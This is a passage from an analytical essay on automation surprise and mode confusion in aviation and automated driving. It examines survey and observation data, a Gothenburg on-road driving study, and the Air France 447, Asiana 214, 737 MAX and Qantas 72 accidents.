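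The accidents were selected because they involved managing the flight path or the aircraft's energy (its combination of speed and height). The working group repeatedly warns that the percentages are not rates for aviation as a whole. They cannot be used to estimate how often pilots choose the wrong mode on ordinary flights.

The observed flights partly make up for this. Observers recorded an aircraft malfunction on 20% of ordinary flights, while malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents. The comparison is rough, because observers note minor faults that an accident board would ignore. Still, accident reports alone would not show how often crews deal with malfunctions on ordinary flights.

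About 1,800 of the 9,155 flights (20 per cent) had a malfunction. These flights are of little use for estimating *q*, the chance that an operator fails to rescue a failing system, because most of the malfunctions would probably have caused no accident even if the crew had done nothing. The PARC/CAST working group complains that hardly any data source records what pilots do right. It found that crews completed only one flight in ten as they had planned it and entered it into the flight management system. They had to change something on the other nine, and each change was a chance to make or prevent a mistake.

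### Errors with modes, programming and the controls

Mode selection errors, meaning choosing the wrong mode or failing to choose one when necessary, appeared in seven of the 26 accidents (27%). The accidents are good evidence that the problem persisted through seventeen years of better training and some redesign. But one accident more or fewer would change the figure by about four percentage points, so the sample is too small to show reliably whether the problem had grown or shrunk.

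Manual handling errors appeared in over 60% of the accidents, or at least 16 of them. This category includes mismanaging the autothrottle and failing to fly the aircraft by hand because nobody noticed that the autopilot had disconnected. Handling errors tended to occur together with difficult transitions from automatic to manual control, poor understanding of the automation, and automation behaviour that pilots could not see. An accident can also fall into both the mode and handling categories. The 60% figure therefore does not measure how much a decline in manual flying skills contributed to the accidents, and the simulator study by Casner and colleagues found those skills mostly intact.

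Airlines and training organisations told the group they were worried that pilots were losing manual flying skills, but few could offer direct evidence because airlines do not usually collect data on this.

Programming the flight management system was still the main input problem in the confidential reports. Pilots type the route, altitudes and speeds on a small keyboard, often while taxiing or after a controller has changed the runway. The PARC/CAST working group found that when aircraft strayed sideways from their route, it was usually because the computer held the wrong route, which the autopilot then followed accurately.

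Typing an entry correctly does not always prevent errors. One airline described a requirement to reach a certain level by a certain waypoint during the cruise. On one type of flight management system, a crew could enter this like any other altitude restriction and the entry would look right at a glance, but the system gave the wrong guidance. A second pilot who checked the entry against the clearance would have found no error.

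Pilots appear to learn much of this after they finish training for their type rating. In a 2011 Boeing survey that the group cites, 61% of pilots had difficulty with the flight management system several times in their first six months on a type, and only 25% said they had been adequately prepared. It took 62% of the pilots between three months and a year of ordinary flying to become comfortable with the system.

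### Why pilots hesitate to take over

In roughly a quarter of the accidents, pilots were overconfident in the automation, and some were reluctant to intervene. The PARC/CAST working group defines reluctance as continuing to use the automation even when it malfunctions or does something unexpected, perhaps reprogramming it while the situation gets worse. In more than half of the accidents, the investigators described crews as out of the loop and unprepared to take control.

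Over-trust sometimes explains why pilots are slow to disconnect the autopilot, but the interviews also revealed another reason. Some pilots lacked confidence in their own flying, had few opportunities to practise, and felt more comfortable letting the automation handle things. A pilot in this position may think the autopilot is doing badly and still expect to do worse. Telling these pilots about the autopilot's limits would not make them disconnect it any sooner.

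Company policy adds to this. Some airlines preferred crews to leave the automation on because it flies more precisely and reduces workload, and a few newer routes require such precision that crews are not allowed to fly them by hand. The working group feared that such policies would erode manual skill and so make pilots rely on the automation even more. This loop is plausible and close to what Bainbridge predicted, but the accident and incident data cannot confirm it. Confirming it would require comparing airlines with different policies over several years.

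Hemant Bhana surveyed pilots at one American airline whose manual encouraged hand flying when traffic and workload allowed (*AeroSafety World*, 2010). Of the respondents, 85% said they flew by hand as much as possible, and 93% were confident or very confident that they could switch off all the automation and fly the aircraft in any weather if the automation went wrong.

Bhana also asked pilots what they did when the aircraft got ahead of them with the autopilot on. Only 15% said they nearly always switched the automation off to correct the situation, and 38% said they did so less than half the time. Keeping the autopilot on can be sensible, since it leaves more attention for working out what has gone wrong. But pilots who are confident they can take over evidently don't always do so.

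### The mode checks that pilots skip

Because modes can change by themselves, many airlines require pilots to watch the mode display, and some have them call out each change. Other airlines told the PARC/CAST working group that constant callouts were burdensome and could distract pilots.

Most of the evidence on whether pilots check the automation comes from their own accounts. In the AeroSafety World survey, Bhana asked pilots at one airline how often they deliberately checked the automation in various situations. Between 273 and 276 of the airline's about 6,000 pilots answered each question.

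| Situation | Check nearly always (86–100% of the time) | Check rarely (30% of the time or less) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a climb or descent, levelling off, or engaging a mode | 76% | 0% |
| A new route that requires reprogramming | 62% | 4% |
| A runway change or similar event that requires reprogramming | 54% | 11% |
| An interruption, such as a problem in the cabin | 20% | 26% |

Pilots check the automation's mode most consistently just after operating the automation, when they already have the mode in mind. They check least consistently when their attention has been elsewhere, for example after four minutes on the intercom about a sick passenger. But that is when they most need to check, because they no longer have the mode in mind and it may have changed without a command.

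Bhana attributes the difference to the airline's manual. The manual had an instruction in bold type to verify the modes in all phases of flight, and pilots' answers to the first question in the table varied little. It contained very little about checking after an interruption, and answers to that question varied widely. Bhana concludes that clear written procedures reduce complacency. They may well do so, but pilots could also have simply remembered what the manual says and given the approved answer, and a questionnaire cannot distinguish between these explanations. His 5.8% margin of error covers only random sampling error, not any bias from relying on volunteers. Pilots who seldom check the mode display may also be less likely to answer a survey about complacency.

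Eye-tracking avoids this difficulty. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and Andrade, 2022) cites a 2001 study by Mumaw and colleagues in which crews typically spent less than 5% of their looking time on the mode display. Polson and Javaux, also in 2001, argued that pilots do not usually neglect the display out of defiance of company policy. Over the years, a pilot learns to recognise how the thrust levers, speed and pitch change after a mode is selected. The abbreviation on the display adds little to that, so the pilot's eye passes over it. This works as long as the wrong mode feels different from the right one. In the MD-88 incident, the captain had no such cue until the aircraft, which had been climbing as expected, went past 5,000 feet.

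Observers found that crews also often skipped checking what a colleague had typed, and that skipping this check rarely affected the flight path. The PARC/CAST working group suggests that the systems have become so reliable that checking has little visible benefit, especially for a crew under time pressure. One airline called the result a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots to be more suspicious.

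Pilots can learn a similar lesson from landings. An approach is unstabilised if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high near the runway, and airlines generally want crews to abandon it and go around. On the observed flights, 87% of unstabilised approaches ended in a normal landing, and another 10% in a safe landing that exceeded some limit, such as touching down slightly long. Crews went around in only 3% of cases, and in 98% of those they exceeded some limit, for example by flying too fast for the flap setting. Because continuing nearly always ends safely and going around rarely goes smoothly, few pilots would conclude from their own experience that they should follow the rule.

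The observers' written accounts showed that crews who called out, cross-checked and confirmed every mode correctly could still end up confused. Crews who avoided trouble had gone beyond what the procedures required by working out in advance what the automation would do after each selection and briefing each other on it. Several airlines told the working group that they had overemphasized modes, and that pilots were reciting abbreviations without relating them to where the aircraft was going.

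In these accounts, problems with modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings that observers gave crews for their use of automation during climb and during descent and landing. This percentage covers only the flights with those low ratings, so it is not the rate at which crews mishandle modes across all flights.

### How often pilots are surprised

The best available figures on how often automation surprises occur come from pilots' own reports. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who reported about three surprises a year each. De Boer and Hurts had already used the same survey in *Automation surprise* to estimate how common surprises are, so the two papers are one piece of evidence.

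The Dutch pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month, or about 336 a year, so three surprises a year is roughly one in every hundred flights. About 90% of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude or speed, and only one respondent reported damage. A tenth of the surprises are serious enough to report, so each pilot has a reportable event about once every three years. An airline with 1,000 such pilots would have around 3,000 surprises a year, about 300 of them reportable, less some double counting where both pilots remember the same event.

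Albano and colleagues put similar questions to 145 Brazilian pilots in 2021 and found an average of 2.01 mode confusion events per pilot in the previous year. A third of the pilots reported none, and about half reported one to three. The average is only approximate because pilots ticked ranges, such as "4–6". One can reproduce it by using the midpoint of each range and counting 20 events for the one pilot who ticked "more than 20". That pilot also reported experiencing mode confusion only rarely. Without that reply, and another that Albano and colleagues consider odd, the average falls to about 1.8.

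Vertical navigation (VNAV) was the main source of trouble. In this function the flight management system calculates a descent and the autopilot flies it, and its three submodes accounted for about 61% of the answers when pilots said which modes had confused or surprised them. Albano and colleagues point to one particular trap, known as a speed reversion, which works like this:

1. The system plans a descent path using a wind forecast, and the aircraft follows the path in a submode called VNAV PTH.
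2. The tailwind turns out to be stronger than forecast. To stay on the path, the aircraft speeds up, within a limit.
3. It reaches the limit and drifts above the path. The system tolerates a deviation of up to 150 feet.
4. Beyond that, the system switches by itself to VNAV SPD, which controls speed and abandons the path.

The aircraft is now above its intended descent path, close to the ground and doing something other than what the crew asked for. The control unit shows "DRAG REQUIRED" only after the problem has developed. The crew may miss an altitude restriction or have to go around.

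Pilots of other aircraft might name other modes. Eighty-one percent of the respondents flew the Boeing 737, partly because Albano and colleagues recruited them through the airline Gol's crew association, and the respondents chose from a list of mainly 737 modes. An older analysis makes the emphasis on vertical modes more credible. In 1995, Vakil and colleagues went through 300 confidential American reports and classified 184 as difficulties with modes. About 63% of those involved the vertical path or speed.

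Confusion was also more common among less experienced pilots. Only 12% of those with under 4,000 hours reported none during the year, compared with 53% of those with over 12,000. Experience probably helps, but senior captains may also no longer register small surprises as confusion, or may be less inclined to admit it.

The two surveys disagree about causes, and that matters because De Boer and Dekker use theirs to choose between theories. One theory, due to Parasuraman and Manzey, holds that pilots get surprised because they trust the automation too much and stop looking for contrary evidence. The other, due to Rankin and colleagues, treats surprise as the moment when a person realises that their understanding no longer fits what they see, usually because they did not know enough about the automation in that situation. De Boer and Dekker find that the second fits better, for the following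 reasons:

- After their last surprise, 59% of pilots reported no loss of trust at all, whereas the first theory predicts a considerable drop.
- In 89% of cases the pilot noticed the problem personally, without help from a colleague or an alarm.
- Pilots blamed too much trust or complacency for only 38 of the 180 events (21%), and a lack of situation awareness for 25 (14%).

The second point is weaker than it seems. The questionnaire asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", so it missed any confusion they never noticed. The third point also has a problem. Pilots most often chose a system malfunction as the explanation, for 63% of events, and De Boer and Dekker took this as a sign that pilots had misunderstood the system, because real malfunctions are rare. They may be right, but this is their interpretation, not something the pilots reported.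 When the Brazilian pilots chose from a similar list, lack of awareness tied for first with high workload, well ahead of malfunctions. It seems unlikely that Dutch and Brazilian pilots get confused for such different reasons. More likely, people are bad at identifying why they were confused, and the wording of the list has a large effect on their answers.

Only the first point largely holds up. Most pilots trust the automation as much after an automation surprise as they did before. That is reasonable when the surprise is a harmless glitch in a reliable system, but it means that the few surprises pilots get do little to calibrate their trust.

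### Sixteen drivers on a Gothenburg highway

Drivers file no confidential reports, and nobody rides along to rate them. The closest equivalent to an observed flight is an on-road study. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, had 16 people drive a modified Volvo on a city highway in September 2022. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, say they build on the first paper's findings, and they report the same month, city, car model, number of participants and average age. The two papers clearly describe the same study, so together they cover only 16 drivers.

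The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. Level 2 was Volvo's own assistance system, which the driver had to supervise with hands on the wheel. A second driver faked Level 3 by driving the car from the back seat with hidden controls whenever the participant switched "automation" on. This Wizard-of-Oz set-up lets researchers study a system before anyone has built it.

The researchers first explained the two systems to participants, much as a dealer might. They said Level 3 would be available only on certain stretches, the car would offer it when conditions were right, and the driver would accept by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel. The drive took about 45 minutes, with about eight minutes of Level 3 in each direction. Drivers talked aloud about what they were doing while cameras filmed their hands and the display. Halfway through, the researchers swapped one display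 for another. Display A came from an earlier study, where it had led to misunderstandings. Display B was a redesign meant to make the system's abilities and the driver's duties more explicit.

Kim and colleagues counted these errors:

| What drivers did | Total | With display A | With display B | Drivers involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched Level 2 off by accident | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Tried to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 16 | 3 | 4 (see below) |
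| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Lost track of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

(The paper's text gives four drivers for the second row and its table gives fifteen. Four is more likely, since Novakazi and colleagues trace all errors of this general type to five people.)

The accidental switch-offs happened when a driver touched the brake or pressed the accelerator for too long. Drivers noticed some time later and did not know why. "Disengaged. Something again," said one. In an earlier on-road study by Wilson and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues cite, drivers often missed the display and even a sound, and found out that the automation was off because the car failed to slow down. Like airline pilots, they learned the mode from the vehicle's behaviour, but they had far less time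 to react.

After a takeover request, three drivers were unsure what mode they were in. Two of them had been using Level 2 before Level 3 and expected the car to drop back to it, but the car switched to full manual control. A driver with that expectation might wait for the car to steer round the next bend. In a 2024 online survey by Kim and colleagues, drivers mostly preferred going straight from Level 3 to manual, but they did not clearly understand how the modes differed. Some drivers will expect a different transition whichever one designers choose, so there is a good case for using one rule consistently.

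Drivers who keep their hands on the wheel in Level 3, as a cautious person would in an unfamiliar car, can think they are already in control and miss the moment when they need to take over. On two occasions, the driver responded to a takeover request only by adjusting their grip. They had been holding the wheel all along and assumed the request was about the position of their hands, so they did not press the buttons needed to take over.

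### Why a better display did not remove the confusion

Novakazi and colleagues reanalysed the recordings, classified the errors differently and counted 64. Of these, 31 occurred with display A and 33 with display B, which suggests that the redesign did not reduce errors. They conclude that most of the errors came from beliefs drivers held before they got into the car.

All the participants owned cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance, and some treated Level 2 as more of the same. Others had read about automated cars and assumed that this one could do what those could. One wanted to try Level 3 in the city because of something they had read. Another thought it could be used "anywhere, everywhere", despite having just been told that it worked only on highways. Some participants could not accept that a car might be responsible for anything, and a dashboard symbol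 is unlikely to change that view. One said, "Legally speaking, I'm fully responsible for everything I do in my car," and kept supervising a system that did not need supervision.

Novakazi and colleagues attributed 24 of the 25 cases of confusion between the two modes to drivers not understanding what each system was for. Some of these drivers could see which mode was on but did not know what that meant, so in Endsley's terms they had perception without comprehension.

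This is probably the right explanation, but the study supports it less firmly than the papers suggest. Kim and colleagues' counts add up to 31 errors with display A and 20 with display B, about a third fewer. The whole drop came from attempts to switch on Level 3 when it was unavailable, which fell from 16 to 3. The other errors together rose slightly, from 15 to 17. Kim and colleagues do not attribute the drop to the display, because neither version showed anything about Level 3 while Level 2 was running, and nothing in the interviews suggested that one was clearer. They attribute the attempts to trial and error. With so few drivers, one person who kept trying could account for most of the 16. Even so, it is awkward that the same recordings show no improvement under one way of counting and a third fewer errors under another.

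Another problem is that Novakazi and colleagues' categories left no way to attribute an error to an unclear display. The researchers traced each error to whichever of four driver beliefs seemed dominant: what the driver thought the system was for, what they anticipated, what they were used to, and how far they trusted it in that situation.

The study does show that drivers made these errors minutes after someone had explained the systems to them in person, with a researcher in the next seat, and that many of the errors remained after a deliberate redesign. Most buyers get less explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest that a display could at least show drivers why an action failed, instead of leaving them to try it again. Neither display did this, so the study did not test whether it would help.

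### What changes over months

A 45-minute drive in an unfamiliar car shows only how people first use it. Some of the errors would surely have faded with practice. The accidental disengagements in Wilson and colleagues' study came early in the trials, and people generally learn not to hit the wrong pedal. False beliefs may last longer, because a driver who never tests a belief won't discover that it is wrong. Novakazi and colleagues cite a study that followed buyers of new cars with Level 1 and Level 2 systems for seven months. How those drivers understood and used the systems depended largely on their earlier experience and their prior opinions of such systems.

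Drivers can also become less attentive as they get used to the automation. A new owner watches the car closely because they don't yet trust it, but has less reason to as uneventful trips accumulate. To see whether drivers then look away more or pick up their phones, researchers have to film the same people for weeks or months in their own routines. These "naturalistic" studies can show habituation directly.

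They are harder to interpret than they look, because drivers choose when to switch the automation on. Suppose that a driver looks away from the road 20% of the time on a quiet motorway and 10% of the time in heavy traffic, and that automation makes no difference to this at all. The driver spends equal time on both kinds of road, and has Level 2 on for 80% of the motorway time and 20% of the time in traffic. The cameras will then show the driver looking away for

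0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

of the time with automation on, and

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%

with it off. Looking away appears to be half as common again under automation, and the whole difference comes from the roads. A fair comparison needs the same driver on the same sort of road with the system on and off, and then again some months later. Even that leaves out the driver's reasons. Someone may switch on Level 2 because they want to answer a message, in which case the phone caused the automation and not the reverse.

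Relying on volunteers is another difficulty, because people who agree to months of filming presumably behave better than usual, at least at first. But if these drivers still look at their phones while the car steers, drivers who aren't being filmed probably do so at least as often.

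## What aircraft accident investigations found

Airliners record both the behaviour of their systems and the sound in the cockpit, so accident investigators do not have to rely on what pilots noticed or remember. Investigators recovered about 1,300 kinds of measurement and two hours of sound from Air France flight 447. They still had to infer some things, including the airspeed shown to the pilot who was flying, which the recorder did not store.

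### Air France 447: a sudden return of control

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, traced the first failure to the airspeed probes, which ice crystals had probably blocked. The captain had left for a rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in charge at 35,000 feet.

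The inconsistent speeds made the autopilot disconnect and removed a protection against stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack, and loses much of its lift. The remedy is to lower the nose. On an A330, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers usually operate under normal law, which limits how far a pilot can raise the nose so that the aircraft does not stall. When the speeds became inconsistent, the computers switched to alternate law, which lacks that protection.

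| Time (UTC) | What happened | What the crew could see or hear | Could they still recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled right | An alarm for the disconnection, but no message about airspeed | Yes, with small corrections |
| 02:10:16 | The nose was rising towards 11 degrees | Wrong airspeeds and a changing list of messages | Yes, by lowering the nose |
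| 02:10:51 | The aircraft neared 37,500 feet, still climbing | A voice repeating "stall", then shaking | Yes, by lowering the nose promptly |
| 02:11:42 | The captain returned, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | Within seconds the speeds vanished and the stall warning stopped | Probably not |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hit the sea | | |

The pilots had 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning, and they needed to do very little in that time. The BEA simulated the flight without the pilot's stick inputs and found that the aircraft would have kept rolling gradually, but its pitch and altitude would hardly have changed. The flying pilot made large corrections to the roll and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed. The false readings had lasted 29 seconds on the left display and at most 61 on the right, so the original fault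 was almost over when the stall began.

The crew's central display showed messages about the consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but none about the disagreement between the airspeeds. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds. Within about 11 seconds, both pilots said they had lost the airspeed readings, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

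The flight director's two bars, which guide the pilot in pitch and bank on the main display, disappeared and came back several times. Just before the continuous stall warning, they were guiding the pilot towards a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Only an abbreviation on the display showed that the flight director's mode had changed, and neither pilot read it out. The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow the bars.

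Later, the stall warning became misleading. It relied on angle-of-attack readings, which the computers rejected whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, which silenced it. A pilot who judged his actions by their immediate results could have wrongly concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and pulling back ended it, although by then the aircraft was probably beyond recovery.

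The flying pilot may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He said he had the impression that they "have speed", moved the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. His training had associated shaking with flying too fast as well as with stalling, but on an A330 this shaking occurs only near a stall. He may also have shared the common belief that the aircraft could not stall, which is roughly true in normal law.

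The crew never worked out what had happened or what state the aircraft was in, and they could not predict when the bars or the warning would come and go. Their understanding failed before their ability to intervene did, because the control surfaces responded to the stick throughout. Judging by Landman and colleagues' simulator experiment, these two pilots were probably not unusual in reacting poorly to surprise.

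### Whether another crew would have done the same

The BEA asked whether a different crew in the same situation would have responded the same way. It had some evidence from other A330 and A340 flights that had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. It studied 13 of these events for which it had recorded data and crew reports.

| | Air France 447 | The 13 other events |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected | Yes | All 13 |
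| Crew applied the unreliable airspeed procedure | No | None |
| Stall warning sounded | Yes | 9 |
| Change in altitude | Climbed 3,000 feet, then fell into the sea | Within about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents |

The BEA lists the crew's failure to apply the procedure as a cause of the flight 447 crash, but the crews that landed safely also failed to apply it. The procedure might still have saved flight 447. The other 13 aircraft stayed safe because their pilots held a normal cruising attitude or descended slightly. Many crews also thought the stall warning was false, so the BEA concluded that other pilots could well repeat the flight 447 crew's failure to react to the first brief warning.

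Surprise can explain the Air France pilot's first pull on the stick, but his sustained pull is harder to attribute to the situation. The BEA found another crew who had first reacted in much the same way. In November 2003, both pilots of an A330 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM pulled back when their autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose reached 13 degrees. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed forward hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet over four minutes. The BEA could only suggest possible reasons why the Air France pilot kept pulling, such as his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

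Airbus, the airlines and the regulators knew about iced probes and the procedure for loss of airspeed. Because crews had recovered each time without straying far from their path, these organisations thought the risk was under control. They did not see that crews were coping without the procedure, so they could not tell how well crews would cope in worse conditions. Air France had begun fitting a different type of probe, and modified its first aircraft two days before the accident.

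Thirteen recoveries are also weak evidence that crews nearly always cope. If one crew in five lost control after such a failure, the chance that 13 in a row would recover is

0.8¹³ ≈ 0.05.

Adding the accident to get a risk of one in 14 would be no better, because accidents always enter the record and recoveries often don't. The BEA had to leave out several known recoveries for lack of data, and some crews surely reported nothing. So for this kind of failure, the true value of *q*, the chance that an operator fails to rescue a failing system, could be well below one in 14.

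French courts have disagreed about who was responsible. In 2023 a court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter, finding that they had made mistakes but no proof that these caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both and fined each the maximum of €225,000. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that the court found the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* says prosecutors focused on poor training and a failure to follow up earlier incidents, whereas the BEA had found that the crew flew the aircraft into a stall. Both companies said they would appeal.

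The BEA's report contains most of the evidence for the prosecutors' argument. It found that the copilots had never practised the airspeed procedure or manual flying at high altitude, and that nobody had acted on the repeated failure to use the procedure. But "solely" goes too far as an account of how the crash happened, because thirteen other crews with similar aircraft did not hold the nose up to the point of stalling. The two conclusions also answer different questions, since the court was deciding criminal liability and the BEA states that its reports are not meant to apportion blame.

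### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that was on but not holding speed

Unlike the Air France crew, who knew that the automation had stopped flying the aircraft, the crew of a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco on 6 July 2013 believed that the automation was still controlling their speed. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway in good weather, and three of the 291 passengers died. The official account is *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

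The aircraft was too high as it neared the airport, so the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. In this mode, the autopilot flies towards the altitude set on the control panel. The crew had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb. About 80 seconds before impact, at roughly 1,600 feet, the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

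That last action changed the autothrottle's mode to HOLD, in which it leaves the thrust levers wherever the pilot has put them and does not control speed. The display showed the new mode, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it. In several other situations, a 777's autothrottle will add thrust if the aircraft gets too slow, and the pilot flying expected it to do so here.

By Degani and Heymann's test, the pilot had a single "on" state in mind, but the machine had two that he needed to tell apart. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) says the pilots "inadvertently shut off the automatic throttle". The NTSB's phrase, "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control", is more exact. An autothrottle that is off may be easier to notice than one that is on but not controlling speed.

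About 35 seconds before impact, at 500 feet, the aircraft was close to the correct path and its speed was about 137 knots, the target for the approach. But the speed was still falling, which a pilot would have seen only by looking at it a second time. Flight Safety Foundation's account of the accident calls the path and speed indications deceptive. It notes that the thrust levers were at idle and the aircraft was descending too fast, both signs that the approach was going wrong.

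By about 200 feet, some 16 seconds before impact, the speed was down to around 118 knots and the crew had realised that they were low and slow. They did not start to go around until they were below 100 feet, when the engines could no longer produce enough thrust in time. A pilot could have pushed the levers forward at any time in the last 80 seconds. The NTSB listed the delay after the crew became aware as part of the probable cause, whereas some reports say that the crew noticed too late. The accident therefore involved a delayed takeover as well as mode confusion.

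The official probable cause consists of four things the crew did or failed to do. But the first contributing factor, as reproduced in *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), is that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had inadequately described the complexities of the autothrottle and flight director, which "increased the likelihood of mode error". The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NTSB*, 2014). The over-reliance probably followed from the poor understanding.

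Boeing disputed that its autothrottle had contributed, pointing to the system's long record of safe landings. That record is weak evidence about the design, because it includes every landing on which the pilot never used this combination of modes, and any on which a confused pilot noticed the speed in time. In 2010 an FAA test pilot evaluating the Boeing 787, whose autothrottle worked in the same way, saw the speed fall in this mode and questioned whether it should. If the behaviour could surprise a test pilot, a captain with about 40 hours on the 777 had little chance of predicting it unless someone had taught him, though he and his colleagues could still have checked the airspeed.

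### The 737 MAX: automation that crews did not know about

The Asiana pilots' manuals described HOLD, but Boeing had left MCAS, the software that trimmed the nose of the 737 MAX downwards, out of the manual for Lion Air's pilots. Barshi and colleagues showed that the pilots also could not stop MCAS by pulling back on the control column. The accident reports describe how this affected three crews.

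Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta at 06:20 on 29 October 2018. A recently replaced angle-of-attack sensor on the captain's side read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS used only that sensor. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, which is the 737's stall warning. The two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS started to lower the nose. The captain raised it with the trim switch on his control column, and MCAS lowered it again. This happened more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea at about 06:32, killing all 189 people on board.

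Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. A third pilot was also in the cockpit. After several nose-down movements, the crew used two switches to cut the electrical power to the trim motor. They adjusted the trim by hand for the rest of the flight and landed at Jakarta. None of them knew that MCAS existed. The captain recorded the disagreeing speeds and altitudes in the technical log but not the shaking control column or the trim problem, so the next crew did not know that cutting power to the trim motor had worked.

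After the accident, Boeing and the FAA told airlines to use those switches. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, one of its sensors suddenly read about 75 degrees. MCAS first lowered the nose at about 08:40, and the crew cut the power to the trim some 35 seconds later. They then had to turn the trim wheel by hand, but the aircraft was flying very fast with its nose trimmed well down, and the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to move. The trim motor had power again by 08:43, and MCAS lowered the nose again. The aircraft crashed within a minute, killing all 157 people on board.

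Boeing had considered this kind of failure during certification and rated it moderately serious. In September 2019 the NTSB compared the assumptions behind that rating with the recordings.

| What Boeing assumed pilots would do | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Readily recognise that the trim was moving by itself | The captain kept correcting it, but the crew never identified the problem | The crew recognised it |
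| Promptly trim the nose back up | The captain did, repeatedly, but the first officer did not do enough | The crew corrected only part of it before cutting the power |
| Follow the existing procedure for runaway trim | No | Partly, but the trim wheel would not turn |

The design process expected a response within about four seconds. MCAS moved the tail at 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A pilot who intervened after four seconds would therefore face

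4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees

of unwanted trim. After ten seconds, the pilot would face the full 2.5, and MCAS could start again five seconds after each correction. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, years before the accidents, and had judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing's simulator tests for certification also reproduced only the trim movement, not the faulty sensor that would cause it in service. The test pilots therefore dealt with the trim without the shaking control column and conflicting airspeed readings that the crews faced. The NTSB concluded that the tests could not show how pilots would respond to the real failure. Four seconds may be a fair estimate of how long a pilot takes to correct the trim when it is the only problem.

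Investigators disagreed about how much the crews contributed. Indonesia's final report of October 2019 lists nine factors, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its omission from the manuals, maintenance errors and the crew's difficulty managing the many alerts. The report says the assumptions about how pilots would respond followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Ethiopia's final report of December 2022 attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB and the BEA agreed that MCAS played a central part, but objected that the report said too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off thrust as the aircraft accelerated past its speed limit.

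That objection has some merit, because a slower aircraft would have been easier to trim by hand. But a crew that has just lost control of the aircraft's pitch while the stall warning is shaking the column has an obvious reason not to reduce thrust. The crew from the evening before survived the fault, but this does not show that most crews would, because they had a third pilot to think while the other two flew.

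None of the three conditions was met on these flights. The Lion Air pilots could not understand software they had never heard of, or predict that it would activate again a few seconds after every correction. Cutting off the trim on the Ethiopian flight also exposed a physical limit on intervention that had not appeared in the other two accidents.

### Qantas 72: recovery without an explanation

On 7 October 2008, eight months before the Air France accident, another Airbus A330, Qantas flight 72, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began to send false spikes in its data. The autopilot disconnected at about 12:40 local time, and stall and overspeed warnings sounded together. Two minutes later the flight-control computers processed some of the spikes as a dangerously high angle of attack and pushed the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the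 horizon. People without seat belts hit the ceiling. The aircraft lost 650 feet before the captain's pull on the stick took effect. It pitched down again, less violently, less than three minutes later.

The crew did not know why the aircraft had dived or whether it would dive again, and no procedure covered the situation. They flew by hand, diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed at 13:32. At least 119 people were injured, but everyone survived. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, published in December 2011, traced the dives to the way the computers handled several spikes at a particular interval. Investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours by aircraft of this family.

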